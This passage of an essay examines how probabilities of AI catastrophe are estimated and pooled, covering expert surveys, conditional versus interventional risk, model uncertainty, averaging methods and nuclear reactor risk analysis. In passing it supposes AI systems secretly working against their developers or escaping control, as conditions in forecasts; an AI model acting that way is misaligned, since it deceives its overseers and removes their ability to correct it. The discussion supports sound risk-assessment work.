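Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median probability of an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, they gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by 62% gives unconditional probabilities of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

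### Why the medians do not add up

A person's overall probability must be a weighted average of their probabilities under each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave the median answers for 2100 would need to give rapid progress a 37.5% chance, because 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. For 2050, the same person would need to give it 25%, but the chance of rapid progress by 2030 can't depend on which later deadline the survey asks about.

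The experts weren't necessarily inconsistent. AI could also progress at some pace between slow and rapid, and the risk in that case may rise differently over time. Medians would cause trouble even without this middle case, because the person with the median answer to one question may not be the person with the median answer to another. Suppose three people all think rapid progress has a 50% chance and slow progress is the only alternative:

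| | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Person B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Person C | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the median overall risk is 10%, while an equal mixture of the two conditional medians would be 6%. Someone who read only the bottom row might conclude that the group was certain of rapid progress. The means would avoid this problem here because all three people give rapid progress the same chance, but they could also mislead if those chances differed. Researchers have to ask forecasters how likely they think rapid progress is, and check each person's answers separately for consistency.

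### Evidence that a policy exists and the effect of enacting it

The LEAP figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%, because the risk in futures where progress is slow may differ from the risk if someone makes it slow. If progress is slow because the research turns out to be hard, dangerous AI is far off for everyone, but if a law holds progress back, anyone who breaks the law may still be able to build dangerous AI. The institute says only that the scenarios partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

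A policy can even look harmful when it helps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or alarming, where an alarming world has frequent signs that AI is escaping control. Governments in the alarming world are much more likely to sign a treaty limiting AI, and the treaty halves the risk in both worlds.

| World | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
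| Alarming | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Calm | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Someone who hears only that governments have signed the treaty should conclude that the world is probably alarming (0.40/0.45, or 89%) and that the probability of catastrophe is 18%. If governments have not signed, the world is probably calm and the probability of catastrophe is about 10.5%. So a forecaster who thinks the treaty halves the risk in every case should still expect more danger in futures with a treaty.

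Someone deciding whether to sign needs to compare the risk if the treaty is imposed in both worlds with the risk if it is imposed in neither. The risk is 11% with the treaty (the average of 20% and 2%) and 22% without it. In notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(catastrophe | treaty) is the probability after learning that a treaty exists, here 18%, and P(catastrophe | do(treaty)) is the probability if someone brings one about, here 11%. A survey that asks for the risk "if there is a treaty" may get either figure, depending on how each respondent understands the question.

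### Yudkowsky's case for action-conditional estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, thinks it will very probably kill everyone if developers keep going. He wants people to stop using p(doom), a term he is sometimes credited with inventing. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a probability of doom for each thing people might do. He also complained that people with the same number may have completely different pictures of what will happen, that most have no training in giving probabilities, and that the figure works socially like an astrological sign. He proposed asking instead for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

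The case for conditional estimates is that an overall probability can't guide a decision that would change it. A government that learns the risk is 30% still doesn't know whether a treaty would lower it to 5% or to 29%. Climate scientists avoid this problem by projecting warming separately for each emissions scenario. Some people who work on preventing an AI takeover also think this way. One of them, replying to the post, described estimating the risk separately for cases in which AI systems do or don't secretly work against their developers, and in which the leading company has a three-year lead.

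Yudkowsky's replacement question got a worse reception. Readers asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" required lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. A defender compared it to asking what would fix a broken door, which nobody expects to be answered with a probability. Another reader replied that it was more like asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for the next fifty years. The second comparison seems better, because a policy on AI would have to work for decades against people trying to get around it. The objection applies to his question but doesn't weaken the argument for conditional estimates, since the answer to "How likely is extinction under this treaty?" is a probability for a specified policy.

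One person's actions barely change the probability of a catastrophe, which is another reply to the objection that no probability makes sense for an outcome someone can influence. A private citizen who compares their best and worst possible choices may find that the risk changes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For that person, the overall probability and the probability conditional on their actions are practically the same.

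Some defenders of individual responsibility answer that similar people tend to decide alike, so one person's choice goes along with thousands of others, as in an election, though how far this is true is disputed. The reply is sound for individuals, but people who make it often agree that international action would lower the risk substantially. Conditional estimates are most useful to people who can take such action, like a president or the head of an AI company, and to voters choosing between candidates. The condition to state is therefore a collective decision, such as a treaty or a pause, rather than the speaker's own actions.

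### Warnings that people heed

Forecasts of catastrophe can also change what people do. Suppose the risk is 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and there is a 20% chance that they will act. The overall risk is then 33%. A forecaster publishes that number, and the alarm raises the chance of action to 80%, which lowers the risk to 12%. Most likely no catastrophe follows, and the forecaster appears to have exaggerated.

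People have the same argument about successful precautions in other fields. Before January 2000, programmers fixed a lot of software that could have mishandled the date change. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented more or the danger had been overstated.

If people act on a warning and no catastrophe follows, that is only weak evidence against the warning. Someone who put the risk at 5% if governments acted gave a 95% probability to no catastrophe, while a sceptic who put the risk at 1% whatever governments did gave it 99%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It doesn't directly test the 40% estimate, because governments did act.

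A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction in advance, but sometimes no single number will be correct once people have heard it. Suppose a government will act if the announced risk is 25% or more, and the risk is 40% without action and 10% with it. If the forecaster announces 40%, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. If the forecaster announces 10%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 40%. Any other figure is also wrong, because the risk will be either 10% or 40%.

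If the government reacts more gradually, a single announced probability can be correct. For example, if the chance of action is always twice the announced probability, announcing 25% leads to action half the time, and the average of the two conditional risks, 40% and 10%, is 25%. But to find that figure, the forecaster would have to know precisely how the government would react. Announcing both conditional risks is easier for the forecaster and more useful to the government, and both remain correct whatever the government decides.

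The published forecasts already include reactions of this kind. The median LEAP expert put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. An expert who expects such restrictions to work will give a lower overall probability of catastrophe than one who doesn't, even if they agree on what the risk would be without restrictions.

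## Doubt about the model, and pooling many estimates into one

Even a forecast with a precise event, deadline and conditions can rest on bad reasoning. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a flood overtops a dam next year at 1%. Part of that figure reflects chance in the world, because nobody knows how much rain will fall. Part reflects uncertainty about the inputs. The engineer used sixty years of records to estimate how often big floods happen, and the true rate could be half or twice that estimate. There is also model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the method is right. If farmers have cleared the forest upstream, the old records may be a poor guide to the river, and more old records wouldn't help.

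A p(doom) merges all of these. One person who says 10% may think the outcome depends on luck that no research could predict. Another may think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is impossible to control, in which case everyone dies, and a 90% chance that controlling it is easy. A good enough experiment on control could move the second person's estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, but it wouldn't change the first person's. Nuclear risk analysts avoid this confusion by plotting how sure they are of each possible accident rate, but people who quote a p(doom) rarely do anything similar.

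### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation of a very small risk usually leaves out the chance that the calculation is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure is really a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

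In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500. Nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw, so checking the argument would be more useful than refining the report's estimate.

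The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. An error in calculation led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, because software used imperial units instead of metric ones.

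The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a particle that would convert the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to make that argument would have to live on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a danger in this case.

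Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but argues that the chance of this figure being wrong is far larger than the figure itself. Mangano's published analysis, with Steven Giddings, was more persuasive. It gave no number but offered several arguments for safety. If black holes failed to evaporate as theory predicts, the survival of dense stars would still be evidence that the black holes were harmless.

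Some critics objected that this reasoning would forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, since no proof of safety is certain. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. They wouldn't cancel for an experiment with a plausible way of causing harm.

Estimates for AI are seldom tiny, and doubt affects them differently. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error might change a 10% risk only to 10.001%. But the chance that someone's reasoning about superintelligence is wrong must be much larger than one in a thousand. Suppose someone gets 10% from an argument they think has an even chance of being wrong. If they would put the risk at 1% were the argument wrong, their overall probability is 5.5%. If they would put it at 30%, their overall probability is 20%. Doubt about the reasoning can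 therefore raise or lower an estimate, and its direction is predictable only near the extremes. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% doesn't already allow for error in his argument, adding a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, with a 50% risk in that case, would lower it to 95%.

### Uncertain inputs in a chain of steps

Doubt about the inputs is easier to calculate with, but it can still produce surprising results when an estimate multiplies many uncertain numbers. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses this to explain the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each. The paper replaces these guesses with ranges.

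The simplest example from Sandberg and colleagues multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of its having none would be about 4 × 10^-44. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, the average would still be 100, but 21% of simulated galaxies would be empty. A few galaxies with very many civilisations keep the average high, while the expected number in the median galaxy is only about nine. With more realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues got a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations and a median of 0.32.

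In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates, writing as Froolow, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates adapted six steps leading to an AI takeover from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 42 readers of online forums gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the group's typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or higher.

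The results are lopsided because one high answer can't offset one low answer. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, whereas changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%.

Bates chose 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, as a headline figure. To calculate it, you convert each of n probabilities into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a 2023 contest, but said the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

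If the simulation is right, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 9.7%, because by the law of total probability it equals the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks. It can't be 1.6%, since about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The Fermi result doesn't apply here. Uncertainty made an empty galaxy more likely because the question was about 100 billion stars at once. For any one star, the chance of a civilisation is one in a billion with or without the uncertainty, and a catastrophe on Earth is like the single-star case.

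Readers also objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you pick each step's answer at random from the two, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's answers. Mixing is reasonable only if errors on one step are largely unrelated to errors on the next. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct.

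The headline figure of 1.6% also depended heavily on the most extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates's more lasting point was that a moderate average can hide uncertainty about whether we live in a fairly safe world or a very dangerous one, and that funders should pay to find out which.

### When the spread matters to a decision

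For a single choice that can't be postponed, only the mean risk matters if the aim is to minimize expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a treaty would certainly prevent it but cause a loss of 5 units. If the risk is known to be 10%, the expected loss without the treaty is 10 units, so signing is worthwhile. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%. The mean is still 10%, so signing remains worthwhile.

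The spread matters if governments can learn more before they choose. If a study revealed the true risk, they could decline the treaty in the safer world and sign it in the dangerous one. Their expected cost would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 units instead of 5, so the study would be worth up to 3.6 units. The study would be worth nothing if everyone already knew the risk was 10%.

The spread also matters when people face the same risk repeatedly. A known risk of 10% a year gives a 65% risk over ten years. If there is instead the same 90% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and 10% chance that it is 91%, the ten-year risk is only 19%. The dangerous world contributes almost all of its 10% in the first year, and the safer world adds little after that. A forecast of "10% a year" is therefore not enough to work out the risk over a decade.

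### Pooling several people's estimates

People who combine forecasts usually choose between the median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds. The five estimates used earlier to compare the mean with the median also show how the geometric mean of the odds behaves. Each of the lower rows in the table changes one of the five estimates.

| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
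|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 82% | 5% | 8.1% | 20% |
| 0.0001%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 82% | 5% | 1.4% | 19.8% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 99% | 5% | 14.1% | 23.4% |

The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. If one forecaster lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, because the difference is less than a percentage point. The geometric mean of the odds falls by more than four-fifths. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has good grounds for such confidence, and a serious fault if they just typed a small number.

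The arithmetic mean of several forecasters' probabilities is right if exactly one forecaster is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it against the geometric mean of odds, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

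Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. The arithmetic mean of probabilities can give different results. Suppose two people give 1% and 50%, and then both learn of a finding three times as likely if catastrophe is coming. They move to 2.9% and 75%, which average 39%. If they had first pooled their estimates at 25.5% and then updated, they would have reached 51%. But this mismatch isn't always a fault in the arithmetic mean. If one of the two people is right, the finding is also evidence that it's the person at 50%, who thought the finding more likely. Giving that person more weight after the update brings the average to 51%.

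In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a version of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that had no time limit. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). (The 14.4% mean mentioned earlier came from a version with a 100-year limit.) The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither average describes a consensus.

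Nobody can calculate the geometric mean of the odds for this survey without altering the data, because some respondents answered 0%, which makes the product zero, and others answered 100%, which has infinite odds. Bates had the same problem and changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%. If one answer in twenty is zero, replacing the zeros with 0.01% instead of 1% lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth.

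Agreement among forecasters doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' did. But the models had learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the errors of 241 equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of two such forecasters with independent errors. The same concern applies to AIRO's median of four models.

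Pooling also hides how unsure each person is. When experts forecast a quantity and give a range for it, a statistician can split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between their central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI-discovered drugs to make up 20% of new drug sales in some year and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100, and so is the variance between the two forecasts. If the experts talked until both expected 30%, but each stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall only from 14 points to 10.

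LEAP's experts resemble this pair. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Getting the experts to agree would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

### Whether such numbers should inform policy

If these probabilities depend so much on doubtful reasoning and the choice of average, governments might do better to ignore them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that nobody can give one for any particular probability of extinction by AI. They don't object to forecasting as research.

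A forecaster with no past cases to count could still justify a probability with a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. No comparable theory covers technological progress or the loss of control over AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates from superforecasters.

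They also argue that a track record could not settle whom to trust. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. He does worse than a flawless rival only on events rarer than 1%, where his squared error is at most 0.0001 larger on average. Detecting the difference with Brier scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

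This argument is strong against anyone who claims to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, but weaker against someone who estimates 10%. If a forecaster gives 10% to 300 events whose true chance is 1%, about three will happen instead of thirty, and the error will be obvious. The more serious difficulty, which AIRO also faces, is that skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to an AI takeover.

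Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

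A decision still depends on a judgement about the risk even if nobody states a number. In the treaty example, signing costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. An official who weighs costs against benefits and declines to sign is acting as if the risk were below 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite its engineers' warnings. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defended using such estimates in policy, and gave as one advantage that others can check who has been right about AI progress.

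These replies justify using a number within a decision, but not presenting it as a measurement. After Hubinger's post, the programmer Jake Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public assumes a percentage from the head of an alignment team rests on expertise and data. Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Leaving it out would avoid false authority but bring back the vagueness of words. A researcher can avoid both problems by giving the number, calling it a guess and explaining what it rests on.

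Harford has a different objection, that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. The forecast could have been perfect and still useless to the company. Similarly, a government that knows only that the risk is 10% doesn't know whether to prepare for engineered viruses, a coup or a slow loss of control. This is a good reason to describe the scenarios in detail, but a government with a limited budget would still need to judge which are most likely. Harford also worries that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics, but deciding how much attention each deserves requires at least a rough comparison of the risks.

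### Stating a range instead

A person who finds a single number too precise can state a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and often explain it with bets. Someone might bet on an event only at odds of 99 to 1 or better, bet against it only when offering odds of 9 to 1 or less, and refuse every bet in between. Their probability for the event is then 1% to 10%.

A range is sometimes enough for a decision. If the risk is between 1% and 10%, a measure that would prevent the 100-unit catastrophe is worth buying at every probability in the range if it costs half a unit, and at none if it costs 20 units. But the 5-unit treaty is worthwhile at 10% and not at 1%, so an official who has only the range needs a further rule. An official who prepares for the worst case would sign. One who uses the midpoint of 5.5% would also sign, but only just. If the range were 1% to 8%, the midpoint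 would be 4.5%, which favours not signing. The ends of the range are also judgements, and people can dispute them as they would a single number.

Ranges also need definitions, because "between 1% and 10%" could describe the bets someone would refuse, the spread of opinion among experts, or how far the speaker expects to move after more research. Climate scientists rate their confidence separately beside many of their likelihoods, which at least shows readers that the two are different. Kauk asked each language model for a best estimate of the probability and a 90% interval around it. The upper end of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium setting, while the best estimate hardly changed.

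## How nuclear risk analysts split up an accident or a war

Engineers had to estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown before one had ever happened at a commercial plant. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

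In 1972 the commission began a study that relied less on such opinions. A team of 60 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years breaking accidents down into smaller failures that were common enough to count. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which explains the principle with coins. Probably nobody has ever seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone who knows the chance of heads on a single toss can work out that the chance of fifty is 0.5^50, or about one in 10^15. The calculation works only because the tosses are independent, and failures of reactor parts often are not.

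### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The standard definition of risk in this field comes from two engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

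R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

To draw this as a curve, an analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The result is the chance of at least a given amount of damage. NRC published these points on the curve for deaths within about a year of a reactor accident:

| Deaths | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
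| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

Each row includes the rows below it, so the chance that one reactor kills between 10 and 99 people in a year is the difference between the top two rows, about 1 in 4.3 million.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it reduces the curve to an average, which equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but few people would regard them as equally bad. "A single number is not a big enough concept," they wrote. The curves for two designs can also cross, so that one design has more small accidents and the other more large ones. Judging which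 design is safer then requires deciding how much worse a large accident is.

A curve also depends on what the analyst counts as damage. The table leaves out cancers that appear years later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, Rasmussen's team estimated about 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades.

Kaplan and Garrick then add the analyst's own uncertainty. They use "frequency" for how often something would happen if the same plant could run millions of times, and "probability" for a degree of belief about that frequency. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that meltdowns happen once in 10,000 reactor-years and once in 100,000. The analyst's probability of a meltdown at a given reactor next year is the average, 0.0055%, or about 1 in 18,000. Someone certain the frequency is once in 18,000 reactor-years would give the same probability.

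They call this format "probability of frequency". It replaces the single curve with a family of curves, each labelled with a level of confidence. For any number of deaths, the 90% curve shows the frequency that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency doesn't exceed.

### From a broken pipe to a meltdown

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 7% of the reactor's earlier power. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes, and the fuel will melt unless an emergency system quickly pumps in more. A thick containment building surrounds the reactor to keep radioactive material in.

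An event tree starts from one initiating event, here the broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. Regulators had usually required backup systems without considering what would happen if all of them failed. In the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability.

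The team put the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a break followed by a failure to inject emergency water at about 2 in a million. Together, these figures imply a 2% chance that injection fails after a break. If injection failed, the fuel would melt and almost certainly sink through the concrete floor into soil that would trap most of the radioactive material. About one time in a hundred, the molten fuel might instead cause a steam explosion that broke open the building and released much more.

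| Emergency injection | Containment | Result | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (98%) | Not tested | No meltdown at this stage | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Fails (2%) | Fuel melts through the floor (99%) | Meltdown, smaller release | About 2 in a million |
| Fails (2%) | Steam explosion (1%) | Meltdown, larger release | About 2 in 100 million |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of a break multiplied by the percentages in its row. This is the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities, so the 2% must be the chance that injection fails after a pipe has broken, not the chance that it fails in a routine test. The two chances can differ because a break in some places could make a pump's flywheel break apart, and a piece of it could then disable the injection system.

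The fuel can also melt later. When the emergency tank runs low, operators must switch the system to reuse water that has collected inside the building. NRC estimated about a one-in-a-million chance of a large break followed by a failure at this stage, mostly because of human error. Adding the paths from a large break to a meltdown gave a total of about three in a million. Analysts do the same for every other initiating event and add up the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a typical total of 3.8 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, or one damaged core in about 26,000 years of running.

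Emergency systems fail too rarely in real accidents for the analysts to estimate the chance by counting failures, so they used a fault tree. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. For example, the emergency systems need both alternating current to run the equipment and direct current to run the controls. Losing either supply is enough to cause a failure, a relationship engineers call an OR gate. If each supply independently has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost exactly 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

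The alternating current can come from either the public grid or the plant's diesel generators, so it fails only if both sources fail. This is an AND gate, and if the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the grid has a 2% chance of being down when the plant needs it and the generators have a 5% chance of not starting. The chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The analysts kept dividing failures until they reached parts with known failure records, such as pumps and valves. They took much of that data from chemical plants and coal-fired power stations.

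### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities at an AND gate gives a very small number, which is often badly wrong if the failures aren't independent. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, needs only one of them, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If instead a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a flood or a mechanic making the same mistake on each, the pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

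This is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Adding a third identical pump would barely help. If the failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing every pump to 1 in a billion, but if the shared causes disable all three, the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000. A different kind of pump in another room, with its own power supply, would reduce the risk more.

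Rasmussen's team found this kind of dependence in the plants it studied. One route to a meltdown starts when the plant loses power from the grid, which happened about 0.2 times per reactor-year. A backup system that helps to carry heat away then has to fail, and the grid has to stay down for more than about an hour. NRC multiplied the three figures:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

The backup system would fail 4 times in 100,000 demands with grid power but 15 times without it, partly because two reactors shared one of the diesel generators. An analyst who used the lower figure for a loss of grid power would have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly four.

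Sometimes the team couldn't tell how strong the dependence was. After a strong earthquake, two safety systems might each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance of losing both is one in a million if they fail independently, and one in a thousand if they always fail together. The team chose 3 in 100,000, which is near the geometric mean of those two figures, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way. That range runs from complete independence to complete dependence, so the calculation added almost no information.

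The team used the same compromise to estimate how often three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent rods would all fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would fail together once in a million attempts. The team's estimate was the geometric mean of these two probabilities, which is one in a billion.

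A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis wrote that the arbitrariness of this calculation "boggles the mind" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group considered the independent case absurdly optimistic, but the geometric mean gave it as much weight as the pessimistic one. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure.

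### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The team estimated a total of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, with a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards, and about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people. According to the executive summary, the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 had the same chance of killing 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American town.

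The comparison made reactors look very safe, and critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed Lewis's group in 1977. The group praised the use of event trees and fault trees but couldn't tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. The original team might have underestimated the risk by mishandling common causes and missing some accidents, or overestimated it by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they did during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others.

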